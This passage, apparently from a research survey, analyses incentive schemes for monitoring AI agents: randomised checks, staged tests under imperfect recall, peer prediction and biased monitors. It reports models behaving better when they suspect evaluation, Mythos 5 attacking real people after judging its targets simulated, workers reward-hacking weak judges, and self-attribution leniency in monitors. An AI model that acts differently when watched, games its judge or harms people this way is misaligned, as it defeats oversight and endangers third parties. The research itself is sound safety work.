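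### Who pays for the checking

In the scheme of Alechina and colleagues, agents fund monitoring by spending one token on each piece of work they submit. If a share b of submissions is bad, a monitor that finds a bad one receives 1/b tokens. When five in every hundred submissions are bad, for example, each find earns 20 tokens. An agent therefore earns one token per check on average, which is enough to submit one piece of its own work.

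Lucky or unlucky streaks could upset this balance. If monitors found many flaws, agents would have so many tokens that nobody would need to volunteer to check. If they found few, agents would have too few tokens to submit anything. The scheme therefore keeps the number of tokens fixed. The submission fee goes to a randomly chosen agent, and when a monitor finds a flaw, another randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the reward. Agents volunteer to check when their token count is below some threshold.

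When violations are deliberate, the designer picks a tolerable rate, β\*, and pays monitors 1/β\* per find. Monitors earn enough only if violations really do occur at that rate, so the system, perversely, needs some bad work. It steers towards the target by checking each submission with probability

1 − β\*/(βκ)

where β is the rate of violations so far. Suppose that κ is 3 and the target is 5%. The system checks two thirds of submissions when violations are on target, five sixths when they reach 10%, and one third when they fall to 2.5%. Planted faults could fill the same role more safely, because they would keep the monitors paid and the company could remove any that the monitors missed.

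In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens settled quickly and stayed stable, and Alechina and colleagues judged performance tolerable with as few as 100. In another equilibrium, nobody ever volunteers, so the designer has to announce the better equilibrium and hope that enough agents follow it. The proofs also assume patient agents that value being able to submit work later, and an agent that runs for only a single session may not value that.

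### Checks that agents can recognise

The calculations so far assume that an agent can't tell checked work from unchecked work. Suppose the company decides in advance which 20 of 100 changes to check, and something about each task hints at whether it will be checked. Workers notice the hint in 18 of the 20 changes the company will check and in 24 of the 80 it won't. When they see the hint, the chance of a check is 18 in 42, which is high enough that they work carefully. When they don't see it, the chance is only 2 in 58, and the expected penalty is about 0.34, well below the gain of 2, so they are careless on those 58 changes. The checks catch only two of the 58, so the company measures a carelessness rate of 10% when the true rate is 58%.

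The simplest protection is to choose which work to check after it has been submitted. Alechina and colleagues do this for that reason, and it works as long as the choice is random enough that workers can't predict it. It doesn't help with planted faults, because a monitor that can recognise them will report every one and skim the rest. It also doesn't help with staged tests, in which developers put an agent in an artificial situation to see what it does.

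Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) analyse staged tests in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. In their model, a principal wants to give a task to an AI that may be misaligned, but cannot punish the AI or restrict its options. The principal can only simulate the task and hide from the AI whether a given run is real. They call this imposing *imperfect recall*, a term for decision problems in which an agent lacks information it once had.

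A simplified case shows why hiding this helps. An AI wants to sabotage one real task. The company first runs nine simulated copies of the task and withdraws the AI if it sabotages any of them. An AI that could count the runs would behave nine times and strike on the tenth. An AI that can't tell the runs apart has to choose the same probability of sabotage, x, for all ten. It succeeds only if it holds back nine times and then acts, which has probability

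(1 − x)⁹x

The AI's best choice is x = 0.1, which succeeds less than 4% of the time because the tests expose the AI 61% of the time, and when it passes them, it sabotages the real task only 10% of the time. With 99 simulated runs, its chance of success falls below 0.4%.

In Chen and colleagues' model, a principal that commits to its testing rule can screen out a misaligned AI during testing and discipline it once it is deployed. By adding tests, the principal can make either effect arbitrarily strong. Screening still works if the principal can't commit, or if the AI gets partial clues about which runs are real. Without commitment, though, testing is useful only if the AI has imperfect recall.

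*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes that AI does not have to forget, but designers can have good reasons to make it do so. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a medical system that identifies possible blood donors and deletes what it learned about everyone else. Many language models forget between sessions by default, so the harder part is keeping the task itself from revealing that it is a test.

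### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

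Suspicion of being checked does not necessarily weaken deterrence. A worker that always thinks somebody may be checking behaves as if the audit probability were high, which is what the company wants. Deterrence weakens when a model can distinguish tests from real work and behaves differently in each, so the 96% figure is less informative than it looks.

Thin but worrying evidence suggests that one newer model behaves better when it has reason to think that someone is measuring its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The drop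 for Fable 5.2 is large, but peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and few real tests are labelled so plainly.

Anthropic has looked for the same thing inside its models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so a reader can't tell whether the model behaved better or worse in those cases.

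In Chen and colleagues' model, an AI that suspects a test holds back because failing has consequences, but Claude Mythos 5 seems to have used the same suspicion as an excuse to go ahead with an attack. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, it tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

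This gives the company a reason to rely more on ordinary work than on staged tests. It can choose which changes to check after workers submit them, and it can plant real flaws from its own past in normal changes. It can also compare how often monitors find planted faults and real ones. If monitors find 95% of the planted faults but only 60% of comparable flaws that users later report, either the planted faults are too easy to find or the monitors have learned to recognise them.

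## Can agents be rewarded for the truth when nobody can check the answer?

The company can test its monitors with planted faults because it knows where the faults are. It has no answer key for many other things it wants monitors to judge, such as whether a design will be hard to maintain or whether a worker understood the request. If it rewards either complaints or approvals, it will get whichever it rewards. But it can have two monitors judge the same change and use each report to score the other. This approach grew out of a method for scoring forecasts.

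### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a monitor estimates that a change has a 70% chance of causing a failure within a week. After a week, the company could reward the monitor with the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome. This encourages exaggeration, because on average the honest forecast earns 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a forecast of 100% earns 0.70.

Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster expects the highest payment from stating its true belief. One such rule is the quadratic score,

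2q(x) − Σ q(y)²

where q(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. A forecast of 70% now earns 0.82 if the change fails and 0.02 if it doesn't, which still averages 0.58. A forecast of 100% earns 1 or −1 and averages only 0.40, and a cautious 50% always earns 0.50. In general, a forecaster that believes p and states q loses, on average, the squared distance between the two, Σ (p(y) − q(y))². Small misstatements cost little and large ones a lot.

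### Scoring one report against another

If there is no outcome to wait for, a reviewer's report can be scored against another reviewer's report instead. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) called this *peer prediction* in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with product reviews and academic refereeing in mind. Each reviewer reports only what she saw. The system uses her report to forecast the next reviewer's report, then scores that forecast against what the next reviewer says.

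In their numerical example, applied to code, half of all changes are well designed. A monitor likes a well-designed change with probability 0.85 and a poorly designed one with probability 0.45. A monitor that dislikes a design still expects a second monitor to like it with probability 0.54, because favourable opinions are common. If the company rewarded monitors for agreeing with each other, the first monitor would do best to approve the change.

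Peer prediction removes that temptation. The system treats a complaint as a forecast that the second monitor will approve with probability 0.54, and an approval as a forecast of 0.71. The monitor that disliked the design believes the first forecast, so under the quadratic score it expects 0.50 from complaining and 0.44 from approving. It doesn't have to calculate any of this if it trusts the system to do so. The method requires different observations to lead to different expectations about the other monitor, which Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. It also requires the other monitor to be honest, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium but may be a bad response to a monitor that lies.

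The incentive to read the change is weaker. A monitor that approves without looking expects a score of 0.537, and one that reads and reports honestly expects 0.559. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 1 point, the company has to multiply every score by at least 46 to make reading worthwhile. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough multiplier always exists, and note that it can also outweigh a rater's personal interest in the verdict. But a multiplier that large may lead raters to work harder than the task warrants.

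The underlying idea came from auction theory. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) studies bidders that know things about one another that the seller does not. The seller can add a side bet on the other bids to each bidder's payment, designed so that a truthful bidder breaks even on the bet and one that misstates its value loses money. The paper shows exactly when such bets let the seller earn as much as if it knew what every bidder would pay.

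### Agents with private aims

A monitor may also want a particular verdict, and the company may not know which. Bergemann and colleagues extend peer scoring to this case in their Proposition 7. Each agent reports its type, including its aims and abilities, and the principal then recommends actions. Write b(s | t′) for the probability that an agent of type t′ gives to the other agents having types s. If an agent reports t′, the others report s, and everyone does as recommended, the agent's reward is

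Λ[2b(s | t′) − Σ b(s′ | t′)²] − u(a, t′)

The bracket is the quadratic score of the forecast implied by the agent's report, and Λ is a multiplier that the principal chooses. The last term subtracts whatever an agent of the reported type would privately gain from the action a, so an honest agent's total payoff depends only on its score. If any agent departs from the recommended actions, the reward is minus infinity. The principal must be able to see the agents' actions to apply this penalty, so the scheme elicits hidden information without revealing hidden actions.

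The proof requires that any two types hold different beliefs about the other agents. Let δ be the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of two types. An agent that lies about its type loses at least Λδ in expected score. It may also gain, because the last term now cancels the wrong payoff and leaves a remainder of at most M, the largest difference between what two types would get from the same action. The expected net gain from lying is therefore at most M − Λδ, and honesty is best once Λ reaches M/δ. The argument does not depend on which actions the principal recommends, so the principal can obtain any behaviour the agents are capable of.

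Bergemann and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, which could be two monitors that both prefer to approve changes. Half of all changes are sound, and neither monitor sees a problem (both are type H). The other half are flawed, and exactly one monitor spots the flaw (type L), with each equally likely to be the one. The company wants both monitors to approve the sound changes and reject the flawed ones.

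An H monitor believes that the other is H with probability 2/3 and L with probability 1/3. An L monitor is certain that the other is H. The quadratic score q(own report, other's report) takes four values.

| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reports H | q(H,H) = 7/9 | q(H,L) = 1/9 |
| Monitor reports L | q(L,H) = 1 | q(L,L) = −1 |

An H monitor expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from the truth and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 from a lie. An L monitor expects 1 from the truth and 7/9 from a lie. Both types therefore expect 2/9 more from the truth than from a lie, which equals δ. Both types value approval equally here, so M is zero and any positive Λ is enough. If L monitors valued approval at 3 and H monitors at 1, M would be 2, and a Λ of 9 would be enough.

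A monitor that spots a flaw gets the top score even though its colleague saw nothing. Pay for agreement would have punished it.

### Reports that carry no information

Honesty is usually only one of several equilibria. Suppose both monitors in the design example approve everything without reading it. Each then always scores 0.83, and one that switched to complaining would score 0.57, so neither has a reason to change. Careful and honest monitors average only 0.56. Economists call this an *uninformative equilibrium*, and *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) lists higher-scoring equilibria of this kind among the defects of the original method. When there are at least three raters, Miller and colleagues can remove the scoring advantage by taking each rater's score out of another's, so that the total is fixed. The equilibrium remains, and agents that share weights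 could easily fall into it together.

The table of four scores also has an equilibrium in which the monitors ignore what they observe. If one monitor always reports H and the other always reports L, they score 1/9 and 1 respectively, and either would lower its own score by switching. The company then rejects every change.

A better remedy compares reports across many tasks. In a simple version for yes-or-no verdicts, a monitor gains a point when its verdict matches a colleague's on the same change, and loses a point when its verdict on one change matches the colleague's verdict on a different change. A monitor that approves everything earns nothing on average, because it matches its colleague equally often in both comparisons. In the design example, honest monitors match 62.5% of the time on the same change and 54.5% of the time on different changes, so they gain 0.08 points on average.

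This version assumes that honest verdicts tend to agree. In the two-type example, only one monitor ever sees the flaw, so honest verdicts match 50% of the time on the same change and 62.5% of the time on different changes, and honesty would lose 0.125 on average. The *correlated agreement mechanism*, introduced in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), instead rewards pairs of verdicts that occur together more often than chance. No equilibrium gives a higher expected reward than truthful reporting, and any strategy of reporting without looking gives a strictly lower one. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the designer needs to know only which verdicts are positively correlated and which are negatively correlated. A variant learns this from the reports, but its guarantee is slightly weaker.

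Other schemes make honesty a best reply whatever the other agents do. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes the general approach of paying each agent the *mutual information* between its reports and a peer's, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other. An agent cannot increase this payment by garbling what it saw. A flat fee would also make honesty a best reply, but it would give agents no reason to prefer honesty, so the definition of dominant truthfulness also requires honesty to earn strictly more than uninformative reports when the peer is honest. The mechanism in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) meets both conditions without needing an ever-growing number of tasks.

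All of these schemes need a supply of similar tasks, and a change to payment code and a change to a button's colour probably don't count as similar. The schemes can also reward the wrong information. If every monitor complains about long changes and approves short ones, their reports will be highly correlated even though none of them has read the code. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on peer grading that found an equilibrium in which all the graders rely on a low-effort shortcut, and no other equilibrium is better for every grader.

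### Shared beliefs and limited rewards

Proposition 7 fails if two types hold the same beliefs about the other agents. For example, a careful monitor and one with a hidden goal of letting flawed code through might both expect the other agents to find 60% of flaws. A bet on what those agents will report then has the same value to both monitors, so it can't separate them. In this case the proof's δ is zero, and no Λ is large enough. If δ is positive but very small, Λ has to be very large.

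This is a serious objection, because a company would most like to uncover an agent's aims. Heifetz and Neeman (2006) raised it against Cremer and McLean's auction result in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*. They showed that the result depends on beliefs revealing preferences, and that full extraction is generically impossible in a suitably broad family of cases. An AI agent's aims might still affect its beliefs, for instance if a dishonest model expects more dishonesty from others, but this would have to be shown for particular models.

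The other standard objection is that rewards have limits. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) reports an earlier finding by the economist Robert that the auction result fails if bidders dislike risk or can lose only a limited amount. Bergemann and colleagues reply that rewards for AI agents can be free and unbounded, but of the rewards a company could offer, only training scores come close to being both.

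The principal also has to know what each type believes. Bergemann and colleagues assume that it does, present their result as a benchmark, and suggest that practical schemes should depend less on such details. Miller and colleagues propose estimating beliefs from past ratings and letting raters state unusual beliefs before they see the product. They acknowledge that the problem is harder when a rater knows something about her colleague's tastes that the system doesn't collect. For example, a monitor that knows its colleague always objects to missing comments can use that to improve its score instead of reporting what it thinks of the design.

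*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring method, the *Bayesian truth serum*, that does not require the designer to know respondents' beliefs in advance. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Answers score highly if they are more common than the respondents collectively predicted, so someone who holds a minority view still does best by stating it.

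Predictions of this sort and multi-task statistics both work poorly for written reports, because there are too many possible texts. Lu and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate how likely one review is given another, which is the quantity the original method requires. In tests on reviews of machine learning papers, the average score fell when they replaced a human review with one by GPT-4, and fell further with one by GPT-3.5. A second version measures what a review adds beyond the paper's abstract, to avoid rewarding mere summaries, and it penalised the generated reviews more heavily. These models are old, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

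### Scoring language models against one another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used the same idea to evaluate and train language models. Several *participants* answer a question. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without and then with another participant's answer in view. The participant whose answer served as the clue receives

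log P(target's answer | clue) − log P(target's answer)

If the clue raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the score is about 1.1, and if it lowers the probability to 10%, the score is about −0.7. Every participant takes each role in turn. The expert never has to say whether an answer is right. The method relies on the fact that someone who understands a problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, while someone who doesn't understand it can't predict the better answer.

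Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any agent more. The proof uses mutual information again, and assumes that the expert interprets answers correctly whatever strategy the participants adopt. A second theorem drops the shared beliefs and shows that honesty is still nearly optimal if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

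(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here I is the limit on how much one answer can reveal about another, L is the limit on how far beliefs can differ, |A| is the number of possible answers, ε is the most an agent could gain by lying, and δ is now the chance that the guarantee fails. A large and varied group helps because a lie tailored to one listener does little to raise the average score. With I + L = 1, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires about 720 participants and 720 experts.

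The experiments used far fewer participants. In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and one copy was told to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about a sixtieth of the size. Qiu and colleagues took 37,079 questions in 85 subjects from standard tests such as MATH and MMLU, required free-form answers, and used the answer key only to measure accuracy. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones.

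This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a model that graded the answers directly, even when that model had 7 billion parameters. The result is impressive for such a small expert, although three of the four participants were honest. Training used only which answer scored higher, so multiplying the scores by Λ would have changed nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a large enough peer reward can outweigh a model's private aims.

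Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest from deceptive answers, using participants with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters and experts with 135 million to 7 billion. Direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

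Their explanation is that a strong expert can predict the target's answer unaided, so a clue has little effect on its prediction, whether honest or false. A weak expert has to rely on the clue, so an honest one helps it a great deal and a false one misleads it badly, which widens the gap between the two scores.

The trend is uneven, however. With Qwen2.5 7B as the participant, a 0.5-billion-parameter expert scored the honest version above the deceptive one on 80% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%, which is worse than chance, and a 7-billion-parameter expert did so on 74%. When the task was to predict which answers were correct, the best peer scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, compared with 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge's grades. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer scores were negatively correlated with correctness (−0.16). Qiu and colleagues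 recommend first trying several experts on a few tasks with known answers, and the company could use its planted faults for this.

The correlation between peer scores and accuracy also varied by subject, averaging 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging whether a program runs may resemble answering the mathematics questions, but judging whether its design is elegant may not, and the company has no answer key for that sort of judgment.

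Qiu and colleagues tested whether the method simply favours whatever most participants say by mixing models from different families and, separately, using equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Larger gaps still helped. They also got similar results with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive. But when two or three of four participants were deceptive and the expert was Mistral 7B, the deceptive participants outscored the honest ones. With a much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

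The method takes more processor time than direct grading, at 20 to 80 hours for the full set of questions against 10 to 30. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on it in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*. They train several models together without labels and measure how informative each response is about the group's combined answer. If the models share a mistake, the combined answer is likely to contain it.

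The equilibrium results also assume that agents update their beliefs by the laws of probability. Feng, Yu and Chen observe in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* that agents that learn from experience need not behave that way, so the results do not necessarily apply to agents in training.

It is also hard to reward an agent for information that only it holds. Qiu and colleagues note in slides about their work that an agent earns nothing for reporting what it knows if that has no bearing on what anyone else will say. They suggest using a larger and more varied group, so that an agent can never be sure it is the only one who knows, but describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution. In the two-type example, the lone monitor that found the flaw still got the top score. This worked because the company knew in advance that if one monitor found a flaw, the other would report nothing,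 which it will rarely know about a new kind of security hole.

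## Can a flawed monitor supervise a stronger agent?

Peer scoring treats monitors as equals. A company may instead want to have a model it trusts supervise a stronger one it doesn't, even though the trusted model has faults and can't do the stronger one's job. People worried about flawed supervisors long before AI existed.

### Who guards the guardians?

The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives, since nobody could trust the guards either. Hurwicz (2007) treated this as a problem of enforcement in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* If guards need guarding, so do the people who guard them, and the chain never ends. A company that adds a monitor for its monitors uses some of its 20 daily checks and then has another monitor that may also need checking.

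Hurwicz thought that the chain of guards could end in several ways. Some enforcement needs no guard, like the devices in parking lots that slash the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit. Software that blocks an action is similar. The chain can also end with people Hurwicz called "intervenors", who are honest and have the power to correct others. Voters can dismiss a supervisor who tolerates corruption, so a finite chain is enough if it leads to somebody with a reason to care. Hurwicz also described a circle of three guards. The first guards some treasure and watches the third, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. The circle works if being watched makes each guard honest, which is a strong assumption.

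Rahman (2009), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, argues more formally that, in effect, nobody needs to monitor the monitor. If a monitor departs from its instructions and the principal could create a situation that would expose this, for instance by planting a fault, the principal can use payments to make the departure unprofitable. If no situation would expose the departure, the monitor's reports must still reveal as much about the workers as before, so the departure does no damage. The monitor might then depart from this new behaviour, and the same argument applies again. Rahman shows that under standard conditions this process ends, because at least one of the monitor's possible behaviours has no alternative that is both profitable and undetectable. The principal can then get as close as it likes to the behaviour it wants.

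This relies on payments large enough to outweigh whatever the monitor gains by deviating. If the company can't offer such payments, it has to decide how much power to give a monitor it knows is biased.

### Three powers for a biased monitor

Bergemann and colleagues analyse this choice in a small model. Suppose one of the company's agents decides each day how many servers to add. Let θ be the right number and a the number the agent adds, both in hundreds, with θ equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The company loses (a − θ)². The agent can see θ but prefers to add θ + b, where b is its bias. If b = 0.3, it prefers to add 30 more servers than the company needs.

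The monitor can't see θ or do the worker's job. Unlike the company, it sees the worker's bias, perhaps by reading the worker's reasoning. But the monitor has its own bias, w, so it prefers θ + w. Bergemann and colleagues compare three powers the company could give the monitor.

With the power to approve or reject, the monitor either lets the worker choose freely or imposes a default of 0.5, the best fixed number. Approval costs the company b², and the default costs 1/12, or about 0.083. The monitor compares its own losses instead, and approves if

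(b − w)² ≤ 1/12 + w²

With the power to limit permissions, the monitor chooses which actions the worker may take. It sets a cap if the worker wants more servers than it does, and a floor if the worker wants fewer. Write d for b − w, the difference between the two biases. If d is between −½ and ½, the company's loss is

d² − (4/3)|d|³ + 2wd(1 − 2|d|) + w²

For larger differences, the monitor imposes the fixed number it likes best, w + ½, and the company loses 1/12 + w².

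When the monitor can set rewards, it attaches a reward of −2(b − w)a to the action a. This cancels the part of the worker's bias that the monitor doesn't share, so the worker chooses θ + w and the company loses w², regardless of the worker's bias.

Suppose that w is 0.1, and that b is 0.3 with probability p and otherwise 0. The company's losses are then as follows.

| Monitor's power | Loss if b = 0 | Loss if b = 0.3 | Expected loss |
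|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09p |
| Limit permissions | 0.0027 | 0.0633 | 0.0027 + 0.0607p |
| Set the reward | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Approval is best for the company when p is below 1/11, or about 0.09. Permission limits are best from there to 11/91, or about 0.12, and reward-setting is best above that.

### Why more power can hurt

Each of these powers includes the one before it, so more power never leaves the monitor worse off, but it can hurt the company because the monitor uses any extra power for its own ends. If the worker is unbiased, a monitor that can only approve or reject will approve, and the company gets exactly what it wants. Given control over permissions, the same monitor sets a floor of 20 servers, because it prefers slightly too many. Given control over rewards, it makes the unbiased worker choose 10 servers too many every day.

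If the worker is biased, the extra power to set a cap is worth having. The monitor caps the worker at 90 servers. The company would have chosen a cap of 70, but 90 is better than no cap. With approval power alone, the monitor approves the biased worker's choice because it is only 20 servers away from what the monitor wants. The company would have preferred the default by a small margin (0.083 against 0.09).

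The monitor's own bias matters as much as the worker's. If p stays at 0.05, the formulas imply that reward-setting is best when the monitor's bias is below about 0.06, permission limits are best from there to about 0.08, and approval is best above that.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, summarises two older results that fit this pattern. Dessein (2002) found that delegation is efficient only if the delegate's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority from real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. In the server example, the company has formal authority over what the monitor may do. But only the monitor knows b, so the more the company lets it act on that knowledge, the more real authority the monitor has.

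### A menu that rewards an honest diagnosis

The company can do better by letting the monitor choose from a menu of rewards. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu (Proposition 10) that gives the company exactly the action it wants, whatever the worker's bias. The company doesn't need to know the monitor's bias either, only an upper limit W on its size.

The menu contains one reward schedule for each diagnosis b̂ that the monitor could make. An ordinary action a, between 0 and 1, gets a reward of −2b̂a. A worker facing this schedule behaves as if its bias were b − b̂, so a correct diagnosis leaves it with no bias. These rewards alone aren't enough, because a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.2 when the worker's true bias is 0.3, so that the worker would choose θ + 0.1, as the monitor wants.

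To prevent this, each schedule also permits two extreme actions, A and 1 − A, and forbids everything else. The extreme actions get the usual −2b̂a plus a bonus of (A − 1)². Bergemann and colleagues chose this bonus so that the worker takes the high extreme exactly when its remaining ideal, θ + b − b̂, is above 1, and the low extreme exactly when it is below 0. After an honest diagnosis, the remaining ideal is θ itself, which is between 0 and 1, so the worker takes neither extreme.

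A must satisfy

A > 1 + W + √(W² + 2W)

If W is 0.1, A has to be above 1.56. Suppose the company chooses 1.6, which makes the extreme actions adding 160 servers and switching off 60. If the monitor reports 0.2 instead of 0.3, it gets the outcome it prefers on nine days out of ten. On the other days, when the right number is above 90, the worker adds 160. The monitor's expected loss rises from 0.01 to 0.03, so it does better by telling the truth.

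The threat of a very bad action therefore keeps the monitor honest, and in the model the worker never takes that action. The company needs neither a second monitor nor any knowledge of θ. But the same threat makes the menu dangerous if the model's assumptions are wrong.

### What could go wrong with the menu

The upper limit on the monitor's bias might be too low. Suppose the company sets A at 1.6 and the monitor's bias is really 0.6. This monitor would lose 0.36 by honestly diagnosing a worker with b = 0.3, but only 0.072 by reporting 0. It therefore lies, and the worker adds 160 servers whenever the right number is above 70. The company loses 0.234 on average, nearly three times what it would lose by ignoring both agents and adding 50 servers every day. Raising the limit to 0.6 would restore honesty, but A would then have to exceed 2.8, and every mistake would do more damage. No limit would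 help against a monitor that wants the most destructive action available, which is probably the monitor the company fears most.

The monitor also has to diagnose the worker correctly. Suppose it honestly reports what it believes, but is wrong by 0.05, too high or too low with equal probability. The worker then takes an extreme action one day in 20, and the company loses 0.022 on average. If the monitor made the same errors with full control over rewards, the company would lose only 0.0125, even though the monitor would be pursuing its own bias. In this example, the menu is better only if the monitor's errors are below about 0.026.

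Current monitors are unlikely to be that accurate, and their errors can depend on how the company presents the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested language models as monitors on four datasets of coding and tool use. The monitors failed to report risky or incorrect actions more often when the conversation showed the action as something the model itself had just done than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling a monitor that the action came from the same model did not by itself make it lenient. A company can partly avoid this problem by showing work to monitors in a fresh conversation. But Khullar and colleagues warn that developers often test monitors on fixed examples that the monitor didn't produce, so the tests can overstate how well a monitor will judge its own actions in use.

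The bonuses are based on the assumption that the company knows how the worker weighs rewards against its own aims. Suppose the worker cares only half as much about the number of servers as the company assumed. The 0.3 reward for an honest diagnosis now shifts its choice by 0.6, and it prefers to switch off 60 servers on about 55% of days. Models respond unevenly to stated incentives, so an error of this size seems quite possible.

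Finally, the company has to leave the worker free to do something extreme, while forbidding everything between the ordinary and extreme actions and enforcing that ban. Sixty missing servers might take a website offline for an hour, but an equally extreme action by an agent that manages a database could do permanent damage. Hurwicz points out that an equilibrium in general rules out profitable changes only among the moves that the rules allow, and agents may be able to make other moves. The proof wouldn't cover a worker that could edit its own reward record, for example.

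For now, the menu is more useful as a proof that a biased monitor can supervise a stronger agent than as a design to deploy. A company that doubts any of these assumptions would be safer with permission limits, which can't create an incentive to take extreme actions.

### Monitors that set rewards in training

The monitor's bias is fixed in the model, however long the worker works for it. During training, though, a worker can learn which mistakes its monitor overlooks and then be rewarded for making more of them.

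*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured this with competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions of the worker, a stronger model based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its verdicts set the training reward. The judge's weights stayed fixed. During training, the worker's reward rose while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were right. In the terms of the formal model, w grew under pressure from the worker.

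Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which saw each solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. The worker's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. This kept the judge's verdicts informative for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a company without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. A still weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round in which the worker answered the critic made up for this.

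The critic also needed restrictions. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably exploit the judge unless the designers restrict it.

It isn't clear whether the gap between judge and worker matters more than the quality of the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics under several judges. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept all of its answers. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, its accuracy stayed at 33% and acceptance rose from 47% to 58%. Even the larger judge accepted some fluent but wrong solutions,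 including one in which every step was correct except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

Across 12 pairings of judge and worker, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up accepting fewer wrong answers (a rank correlation of −0.69). In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its worker was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead. This suggests that a company should choose a judge for its skill, not just for its lead over the worker. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the effects of skill and lead. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, so the experiment has little bearing on judges much weaker than their workers.

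### Using one worker's bias against another's

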